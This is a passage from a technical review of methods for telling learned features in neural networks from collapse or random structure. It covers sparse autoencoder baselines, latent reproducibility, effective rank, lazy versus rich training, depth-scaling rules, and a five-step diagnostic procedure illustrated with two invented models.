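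Random layers may also add sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and Gaussian noise through a random feedforward network, and in both cases SAEs could encode the outputs more sparsely than the inputs at the same explained variance. They left open whether this effect or the structure of the text explains more of the results.

Some earlier comparisons did find differences between trained and random networks. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found clearly different explanation scores for trained and random one-layer transformers, which fits the larger gap in small Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that concepts in language are often sparse in the input, while useful concepts in chess may not be. As with probes,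 it also matters that a network has to compute a knight's position from the moves so far, whereas a word's identity is already in its embedding.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that reproducibility separates trained networks from random ones better than explanation scores do. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer from different starting weights. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs contained a match, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. About 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent unstable. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply and most latents were unstable, although many still received high explanation scores.

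Unstable latents may still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs together spanned similar subspaces, so the SAEs may have learned different axes for roughly the same subspace. The share of unstable latents also depends on the type of SAE. It was below 1 per cent in SAEs trained with a penalty on activation size, so a comparison between trained and random networks should use the same type for both.

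They also found that stable latents mattered more for reconstruction and prediction, which seems to contradict the result on the 50 most important latents. But they removed random samples of stable and unstable latents, whereas Delisle and Tan found the problem mainly at the very top of the ranking. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across all latents.

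Some methods can also tell trained networks from random ones without SAEs. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in the raw coordinates of three models. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the average score was 0.80 for the trained model and 0.61 for a random one. The random controls used only one set of starting weights per model.

### Dictionaries with random parts

An SAE may not find useful features even if the network has learned them. Korznikov and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each example was the sum of about 20 of them. The most common features occurred in about 6 per cent of examples and the rarest in about three in a million. Four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents, explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the true features, but the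 other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These rates may not carry over to language models. The artificial data had one active feature for every five dimensions, while a typical SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-2B used one active latent for every 14 dimensions. But real features are correlated, which the researchers expect to make recovery harder.

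The tests on real models restricted parts of the SAE in three ways. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but the cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder's directions.

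Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines scored close to full training, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the better random initialisation for each baseline.

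| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline matched full training on every score. Across three layers of two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. This suggests that training an SAE has some benefit, but a good score is still weak evidence of a good dictionary.

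The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its latents can still learn a good deal about real features. A unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach a cosine of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ with any feature at right angles to that direction. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 lowers this limit to 0.31. The editing score was still 0.681 under that restriction, so the decoder does not need close alignment with the features to achieve much of its performance.

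The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit with no effect should score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The baselines scored close to the fully trained SAEs there mostly because none of the SAEs edited the models well.

Sparse probing chooses the best latent from tens of thousands, so even a random dictionary is likely to contain some that correlate with the concept. The test is also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the one-latent version on a fixed SAE and estimated that scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the frozen decoder and full training in the table is 0.029, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three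 seeds, which should reduce the noise. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five needed a difference of only 0.004.

Probing scores still contain some information about the dictionary, since one-latent probing scores in Chanin's artificial data had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well SAEs recovered the true features. Two other scores in the same benchmark suite could fall as an SAE trained, which would make an untrained SAE look better. Chanin also cites Kantamneni et al. (2025), who found that probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary linear probes. An ordinary probe is therefore usually the better tool when a property has labels.

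### Latents that are active on many tokens

Most SAE latents are active on few tokens, but some, called dense latents, are active on more than a tenth of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested the common suspicion that dense latents are artefacts of SAE training. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the representations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect.

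The dense latents therefore reflect something in the representations, but the network may not have learned it, because untrained networks can also have directions that all inputs share. Interventions provide better evidence of learning. Removing the directions of some dense latents changed the certainty of the model's next-token predictions much more than removing the directions of randomly chosen latents did.

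Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. One such pair lies mostly along the first principal component, and its meaning is unclear. Other dense latents track the position in a sentence or the first letter of the next word.

The meaning of some pairs seems to depend on the text. In one document, one latent of a pair followed facts about a casino and the other followed the search for a buyer. In another document, the same two latents followed healthcare and a press conference. Steering the model with latents from several such pairs moved its continuation towards the topic each latent had marked in the same text. An automatic explanation that assumes one fixed meaning could miss what such a latent does. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the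 dense latents, and some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Comparing dictionaries from different layers

In Gemma 2 2B, dense latents in the early layers mostly track position and word type, those in the middle layers follow topics, and those in the last layers affect the output. The number of dense latents is stable through the middle of the network and rises in the last two layers.

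Reproducibility also changes with depth, but the pattern varies by model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents grew with depth in GPT-2 and that instability generally fell in Gemma-2, while some Pythia models did not follow this pattern. Latents with a match in the next layer were mostly stable. Some of these matches may be features that the residual stream carried forward unchanged.

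The benefit of training the dictionary may also depend on the layer. For JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues' best baseline scored 0.702 in one-latent probing at layer 12, compared with 0.704 for full training. At layer 19 the gap was larger, with 0.736 for the baseline and 0.813 for full training. Many of these scores had standard deviations of about 0.03 to 0.04, and two layers are too few to establish a trend.

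A dominant direction can make layers look more different than they are. In Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component accounted for 93 to 94 per cent of the variance at blocks 3 and 12, but only 11 per cent at the final block. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs at all three depths and checked how many of the 50 most important latents had a match in another run.

| Block | Standard SAE | First component removed before training |
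|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 68% |
| 12 | 8% | 92% |
| 23 (final) | 96% | No improvement |

With standard SAEs, the middle layer seems to have almost no reproducible important features, while the final layer has many. Removing the dominant direction eliminates most of that difference.

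## Tests that tell learned features from degenerate convergence

A layer with low rank may belong to a model whose training failed, to an accurate classifier that maps the images of each class to nearly the same vector, or to a healthy language model in which one token's vector is much larger than the rest. High rank is ambiguous too, because random scatter also spreads over many directions.

Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, compared two text encoders with the same architecture and nearly the same rank. They trained the first to give a misspelled text and its clean version similar representations, and the second to predict the clean text's characters. On a test of recovering the clean content from misspelled text, the first scored 13.5 per cent and the second 98.8 per cent. They also proved that a representation can fill every direction equally and contain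 nothing useful. For example, if two versions of a text come with the same random numbers attached and the encoder outputs only those numbers, the two representations agree exactly and have full rank but contain no information about the text.

Even when two layers contain the same information, a probe can read some properties less accurately from the layer with the higher effective rank. For example, if one layer has variances of 1.8 and 0.2 along two independent directions and another has variances of 1.2 and 0.8, their effective ranks are 1.38 and 1.96. For a regression probe with a fixed penalty on its weights, the error on a property along the first direction rises from 0.13 in the first layer to 0.21 in the second. The error on a property along the second direction falls from 0.69 to 0.31.

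Rank also depends on training settings. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* examined 108 small models, mainly through the matrix that turns the final representation into token scores. Larger batches raised this matrix's effective rank and weaker weight decay lowered it, without consistently affecting performance. Some models trained on little data with large batches had high rank but poor loss. The paper recommends comparing ranks only between models with matched training settings.

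### A map of trained and untrained language models

Song and colleagues use two numbers instead of one. Document distinguishability ($u$) is the size of a document's offset from the other documents relative to the spread of its tokens, and document dimension ($d_C$) is the number of directions in which its tokens vary.

They used 32 books, 32 scientific papers and 32 government reports, and ran up to 16,384 tokens of each through every model.

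The 156 untrained runs used the architectures and trained embeddings of eight trained models, but with random weights inside the blocks. In the later layers, 58 runs were mostly in a collapse region with large $u$ and small $d_C$, 90 were mostly in a noise region with small $u$ and large $d_C$, and the other eight were mostly in the central region where the trained models settle.

The trained models entered that region after about a tenth of their depth and stayed there. They typically differed from their group's average position by a factor of only 1.2. Untrained runs that used the same random initialization scheme on different architectures typically differed from theirs by a factor of 1.9 to 24.

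The centre of the trained group, at $u=1.08$ and $d_C=117$, describes a moderate state. A document's tokens vary in about 117 directions. Measured from the mean of the other documents, two tokens of the same document have an average cosine of roughly

$$\frac{u}{\sqrt{d_C}+u}=\frac{1.08}{10.8+1.08}=0.09 .$$

This small shared component still helps identify a document. Song and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell which of the 96 documents a single token came from, and the classifiers' accuracy rose with this number across 155 blocks of five models.

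### Why position on the map is not enough

An untrained network can pass through the central region by chance. At step 0 of training, 89 per cent of the late-layer states of Pythia-1.4B lay inside it. Song and colleagues therefore also modelled how documents move from layer to layer. With $x_t=(\log_{10}u,\ \log_{10}d_C)$ for a document's position after block $t$ and $v_t=x_t-x_{t-1}$ for its latest step, they fitted

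$$v_{t+1}=\kappa\,v_t+F(x_t)+\text{noise}.$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how much of one step carries over into the next, and $F$ is the average push at a given position. One fit of the equation uses all the untrained runs, and another uses all the trained models.

In the untrained runs, $\kappa$ was 0.29. The push near the centre formed a saddle, drawing documents inwards along one direction and driving them outwards along another, towards either collapse or noise. In the trained models, $\kappa$ was about zero and the push pointed inwards from every side. Small deviations grew by about 2.2 per cent per layer in the untrained runs and shrank by about 1.1 per cent per layer in the trained models. Over 40 layers, these rates would multiply a deviation by 2.4 and 0.64 respectively.

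The estimate for the trained group is uncertain. Its reported interval, which covers only the middle 68 per cent of resampled results, runs from 0.5 to 3 per cent per layer. But deviations shrank in all eight models when Song and colleagues analysed each one separately, and they still shrank when the analysis left out any one architecture or half of the documents.

The motion also correctly identified the untrained Pythia. At step 0, successive steps through its later layers pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.99, so the documents were only passing through. Between training steps 256 and 512, the share of late-layer states in the central region rose from almost none to the vast majority, and $\kappa$ fell from about 0.5 to nearly zero.

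Using the map as a general test would be premature. Five of the eight trained models belong to the Qwen family, and all the measurements come from one collection of 96 documents. Song and colleagues drew the boundary of the central region from the same eight models, so these models stay inside it partly by definition, though their small scatter does not follow from how the boundary was drawn. Pythia-1.4B finished training at $u=0.63$ and $d_C=27$, far outside that scatter, although its shorter inputs of 2,048 tokens may explain some of the gap.

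More importantly, the comparison contains no model whose training failed halfway, and such a model might resemble either group. The two numbers also summarise whole documents, so a model could be exactly at the centre and still lack the feature a researcher is looking for.

### Whether the layer learned anything

In lazy training, a network fits its data while its internal representations stay almost as they were at the start. In rich training, they change to suit the task. Researchers often distinguish the two with the neural tangent kernel. For a network with output $f$ and weights $w$, it is

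$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w}\cdot\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w},$$

which measures how much a small training step on input $x'$ changes the output for $x$. If the kernel stays fixed, training is equivalent to fitting a fixed kernel method, as *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) explains. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) measures the total change from the initial weights $w_0$ as

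$$\frac{\lVert\Theta(w)-\Theta(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert\Theta(w_0)\rVert}.$$

The difference shows up in a network with two weights, $f(x)=s\,(w_1w_2-1)\,x$, where both weights start at 1 and $s$ is a fixed output scale. Training the network to satisfy $f(1)=1$ increases both weights equally until $w_1w_2=1+1/s$, which changes the kernel by a fraction $1/s$. Each weight grows by only 0.5 per cent and the kernel by 1 per cent when $s=100$, but each weight grows by 41 per cent and the kernel doubles when $s=1$. Both networks fit the target exactly, but the hidden representation $w_1x$ changes substantially only in the second.

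The tangent kernel describes the whole network, but a researcher can test a single layer by comparing the inner products between its representations of different inputs before and after training. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) makes this comparison while ignoring overall scale, so a CKA near 1 between a layer and its untrained copy suggests that the layer has barely learned. The comparison should go back to initialisation. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) describes earlier work in which the kernel changed rapidly at the start of training and then stayed nearly fixed, so comparing two late checkpoints could make a network that had learned a great deal look lazy.

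A large change, on the other hand, may be harmful, since a training run that collapses also moves its representations far from where they started. Even in successful runs, rich training does not always produce useful features. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) gives an example with handwritten digits whose images also encode the label, in which richer training did not improve generalisation.

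Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, propose a measure tied to the task, called manifold capacity. It is high if a flat boundary can separate the point clouds of different classes even after a random projection to a few dimensions. For clouds of relative radius $R$ and dimension $D$, it is approximately

$$\frac{1+R^{-2}}{D}.$$

Halving the radius from 1 to 0.5 therefore raises capacity from $2/D$ to $5/D$. In their experiments, capacity tracked how rich the training was more closely than weight change or the alignment of the kernel with the labels did. But it measures the separation of the classes the researcher chose, and gives little information about anything else in the layer.

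*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019, not the similarly titled paper by Zhou and colleagues) tests whether a network's output depends on a given layer, which neither kernel change nor capacity shows. It resets one layer of a trained network to its initial weights, leaves the others unchanged, and measures performance without further training. A variant uses fresh random weights instead.

How much a layer's weights change during training is a poor substitute for testing what happens when the layer is reset. According to *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), the later layers of common image classifiers tended to change a lot during training, yet resetting them did little harm. Masarczyk and colleagues found the opposite in their tunnel experiments, where the later layers had changed less but resetting them badly damaged the network. A reset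 can exaggerate a layer's importance, since the layers after it then receive inputs unlike those they received in training.

### Scaling rules that keep deep layers learning

Some methods try to prevent lazy layers in advance. They multiply the output of each block by a power of the number of layers $L$,

$$x\leftarrow x+L^{-\alpha}F(x),$$

and adjust the learning rate to match. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, proposed $\alpha=1/2$, a rule they call depth-μP. At the start of training, the blocks make $L$ independent contributions of size $1/\sqrt L$, whose sum has a size of about 1 at any depth. The changes that training makes to these contributions are strongly correlated across layers, so each has to be only about $1/L$ for the total change to stay near 1. With the Adam optimiser, this requires dividing the learning rate by $\sqrt L$ as well.

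Yang and colleagues proved that this choice is best for blocks with a single weight matrix. With a larger $\alpha$, neighbouring layers produce similar outputs, which Yang and colleagues regard as redundant. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) later proved in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* that such single-matrix networks approach a well-defined limit as they get deeper, and that features still change during training in this limit. Transformer blocks have more than one weight matrix in sequence, and for these Yang and colleagues found that every choice of $\alpha$ has drawbacks.

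Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for $\alpha=1$, which they call CompleteP. Their reason is easiest to see in a block with two scalar weights, $h\leftarrow h+L^{-\alpha}w_2w_1h$. If training changes both weights by $\epsilon$, the block's output changes by

$$L^{-\alpha}\big[(w_1+w_2)\,\epsilon+\epsilon^2\big]h .$$

The first term is the change a linear model of the block would predict, and the second comes from the two weights changing together. To keep the total change stable, $\epsilon$ has to scale as $L^{\alpha-1}$, so the ratio of the second term to the first scales the same way. Going from 4 to 64 layers cuts this ratio to a quarter when $\alpha=1/2$ but leaves it unchanged when $\alpha=1$.

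Dey and colleagues call a layer lazy if this nonlinear part becomes negligible as the network gets wider and deeper. Such a layer can still change its representation considerably, so being lazy in this sense is a weaker condition than having a frozen kernel.

In the experiments, only $\alpha=1$ kept the best learning rate stable from 2 to 128 layers. The losses below are for models with 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. The baseline adjusts its settings for width but not for depth.

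| Layers | Baseline | $\alpha=1/2$ | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 179 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

CompleteP needed 11.8 per cent less computation than the baseline at 32 layers and 34.4 per cent less at 179. The very deep model was still worse than the shallower one, so the rule reduces the harm from extra depth but does not remove it. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) derives the same $1/L$ scaling for a family of optimisers that treat each weight matrix as a whole.

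Better loss does not show which layers learned more. Similarity between neighbouring layers, one of the usual warning signs of collapse, is less informative under CompleteP because each block contributes only about $1/L$ of the stream, so neighbouring layers look alike even if every block has learned something useful. An untrained copy of the network looks even more uniform. If 48 blocks each add an independent random vector 1/48 as long as the starting vector, the sum of these additions is about $1/\sqrt{48} \approx 0.14$ times as long as the starting vector, and the first and last representations have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

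### A procedure in five steps

These tests are more useful together. Separate studies support most of the steps below, but their order is based on reasoning. Testing the whole procedure would require models already known to have learned features or failed to.

1. **Remove outlier tokens and the mean.** The experiments on massive activations support comparing the rank before and after each removal. The cut-off for an outlier is a convention, so it is worth trying several. Song and colleagues used eight times the median length.

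2. **Measure similarity across tokens and across inputs separately.** The map by Song and colleagues shows that the two can move in opposite directions. After centring, use a rank or a ratio of spreads instead of the mean cosine. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that $n$ centred vectors of equal length have a mean cosine of exactly $-1/(n-1)$ whatever their arrangement, because they sum to zero. This is why the four centred tokens in the earlier example had a mean cosine of −0.33.

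3. **Compare with an untrained copy and with earlier checkpoints.** Abrahao found about ten times less category structure in untrained language models than in trained ones. He also compared clusters of token representations with random Gaussian points of the same covariance, which reproduced the apparent separation to within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75. This control is strict, because the categories themselves help to shape the covariance. Several checkpoints are better than one. In Pythia, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand steps and fell to 5 to 7 per cent by mid-training, before partly recovering in four of six model sizes. The models kept improving throughout, so a fall in class structure need not mean failure.

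4. **Probe for the trained task and for unrelated properties.** Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with increasingly rich dynamics. At the richest settings, accuracy on those classes held up while a probe for the classes of CIFAR-100 became much worse. This pattern suggests useful merging, whereas failed training should harm both kinds of probe. The second half of that prediction is reasoned. Control tasks help to rule out a probe that has memorised its labels, and dictionaries need random baselines of their own.

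5. **Intervene on the candidate feature and measure the output.** Add the feature where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present, and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. Resetting the layer to its initial weights provides a broader check. Published experiments support both kinds of intervention, but not as a way of sorting useful collapse from failed training. The average gradient outer product can suggest which directions to try.

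The table shows the pattern to expect from each kind of collapse. The columns on rank and similarity come mostly from measurements or proofs. The last column comes largely from reasoning, except for massive activations, where the experiments described by Fahradyan and colleagues support it.

| What happened | Rank after step 1 | Similarity | Probes | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank collapse in failed training | Low | Tokens of one text nearly identical | Poor here, possibly good in early layers | Little effect on the output, even in early layers |
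| Neural collapse or tunnel | Near or below the number of classes | Inputs of one class merge, classes move apart | Very good for the trained classes, weaker for other properties | Moving an input to another class mean changes the answer |
| Massive activation | Much higher than before | Ordinary tokens stay distinct | Good after rescaling | Deleting the outlier does damage, replacing it with its average does little |
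| Layers that barely change | Same as at the previous layer | Same as at the previous layer | Same as at the previous layer | Removing a feature where it arises removes it here too |
| Untrained, small weights | Low | Tokens bunch together, documents stay distinct | Find only what the input already made readable | No consistent effect on the task |
| Untrained, large weights | High | Tokens scatter, documents are hard to tell apart | Poor | No consistent effect on the task |

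Real models can show several patterns at once. For example, a language model may have both a massive activation and late layers that barely change. The table is therefore better for ruling out explanations than for choosing one.

### Two invented models with the same rank

The table illustrates the procedure with made-up numbers for two invented models, A and B. Both are 48-layer transformers trained to sort news articles into ten equally common topics using the last token's representation. Model A succeeded. Model B learned for a while, then collapsed, and now gives every article the same topic.

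| Invented measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank across articles, last layer, mean removed | 10 | 10 |
| CKA between the last layer and its untrained copy | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Stable rank of the tokens in one article, last layer, outliers and mean removed | 12 | 1.1 |
| Topic probe, last layer of the untrained copy | 41% | 41% |
| Topic probe, layer 6 | 72% | 70% |
| Topic probe, last layer | 94% | 11% |
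| Probe for which of four newspapers printed the article, layer 6 | 61% | 58% |
| The same newspaper probe, last layer | 35% | 26% |
| Answers that follow a topic transplanted at layer 6 | 66% | 0% |
| Answers that follow a topic transplanted at the last layer | 91% | 0% |

Effective rank cannot distinguish the models because it is about ten in both. In A, the ten topic means span nine directions, and a little remaining variation brings the effective rank to about ten. In B, the ten directions are unrelated to topic. CKA doesn't help either, because training moved both models far from their starting point.

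In B, the tokens within an article differ along little more than one line. This suggests failure but does not prove it, because a classifier that needs only the topic could merge an article's tokens and still answer correctly. The topic probe is stronger evidence, because B's last layer scores below its untrained copy, which means training made the topic harder to read there.

The newspaper probe gets worse with depth in both models, but for different reasons. In A, the topic probe improves as the newspaper probe gets worse, which matches the tunnel effect, so an earlier layer of A is better for studying newspapers. In B, both probes fall to about chance.

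A researcher could most easily go wrong at layer 6, where the topic is almost equally readable in both models and a sparse autoencoder might find a clear topic feature in each. When the researcher transplants the topic from one article to another, the answer usually changes to match in A but never in B. The feature in B may be left over from before the collapse, which the researcher could check by repeating the transplant on an earlier checkpoint. If the answer changes to match there, B once used the feature and later lost the connection between it and the output. The repair experiments on collapsed transformers suggest that this connection may be hard to restore fully.
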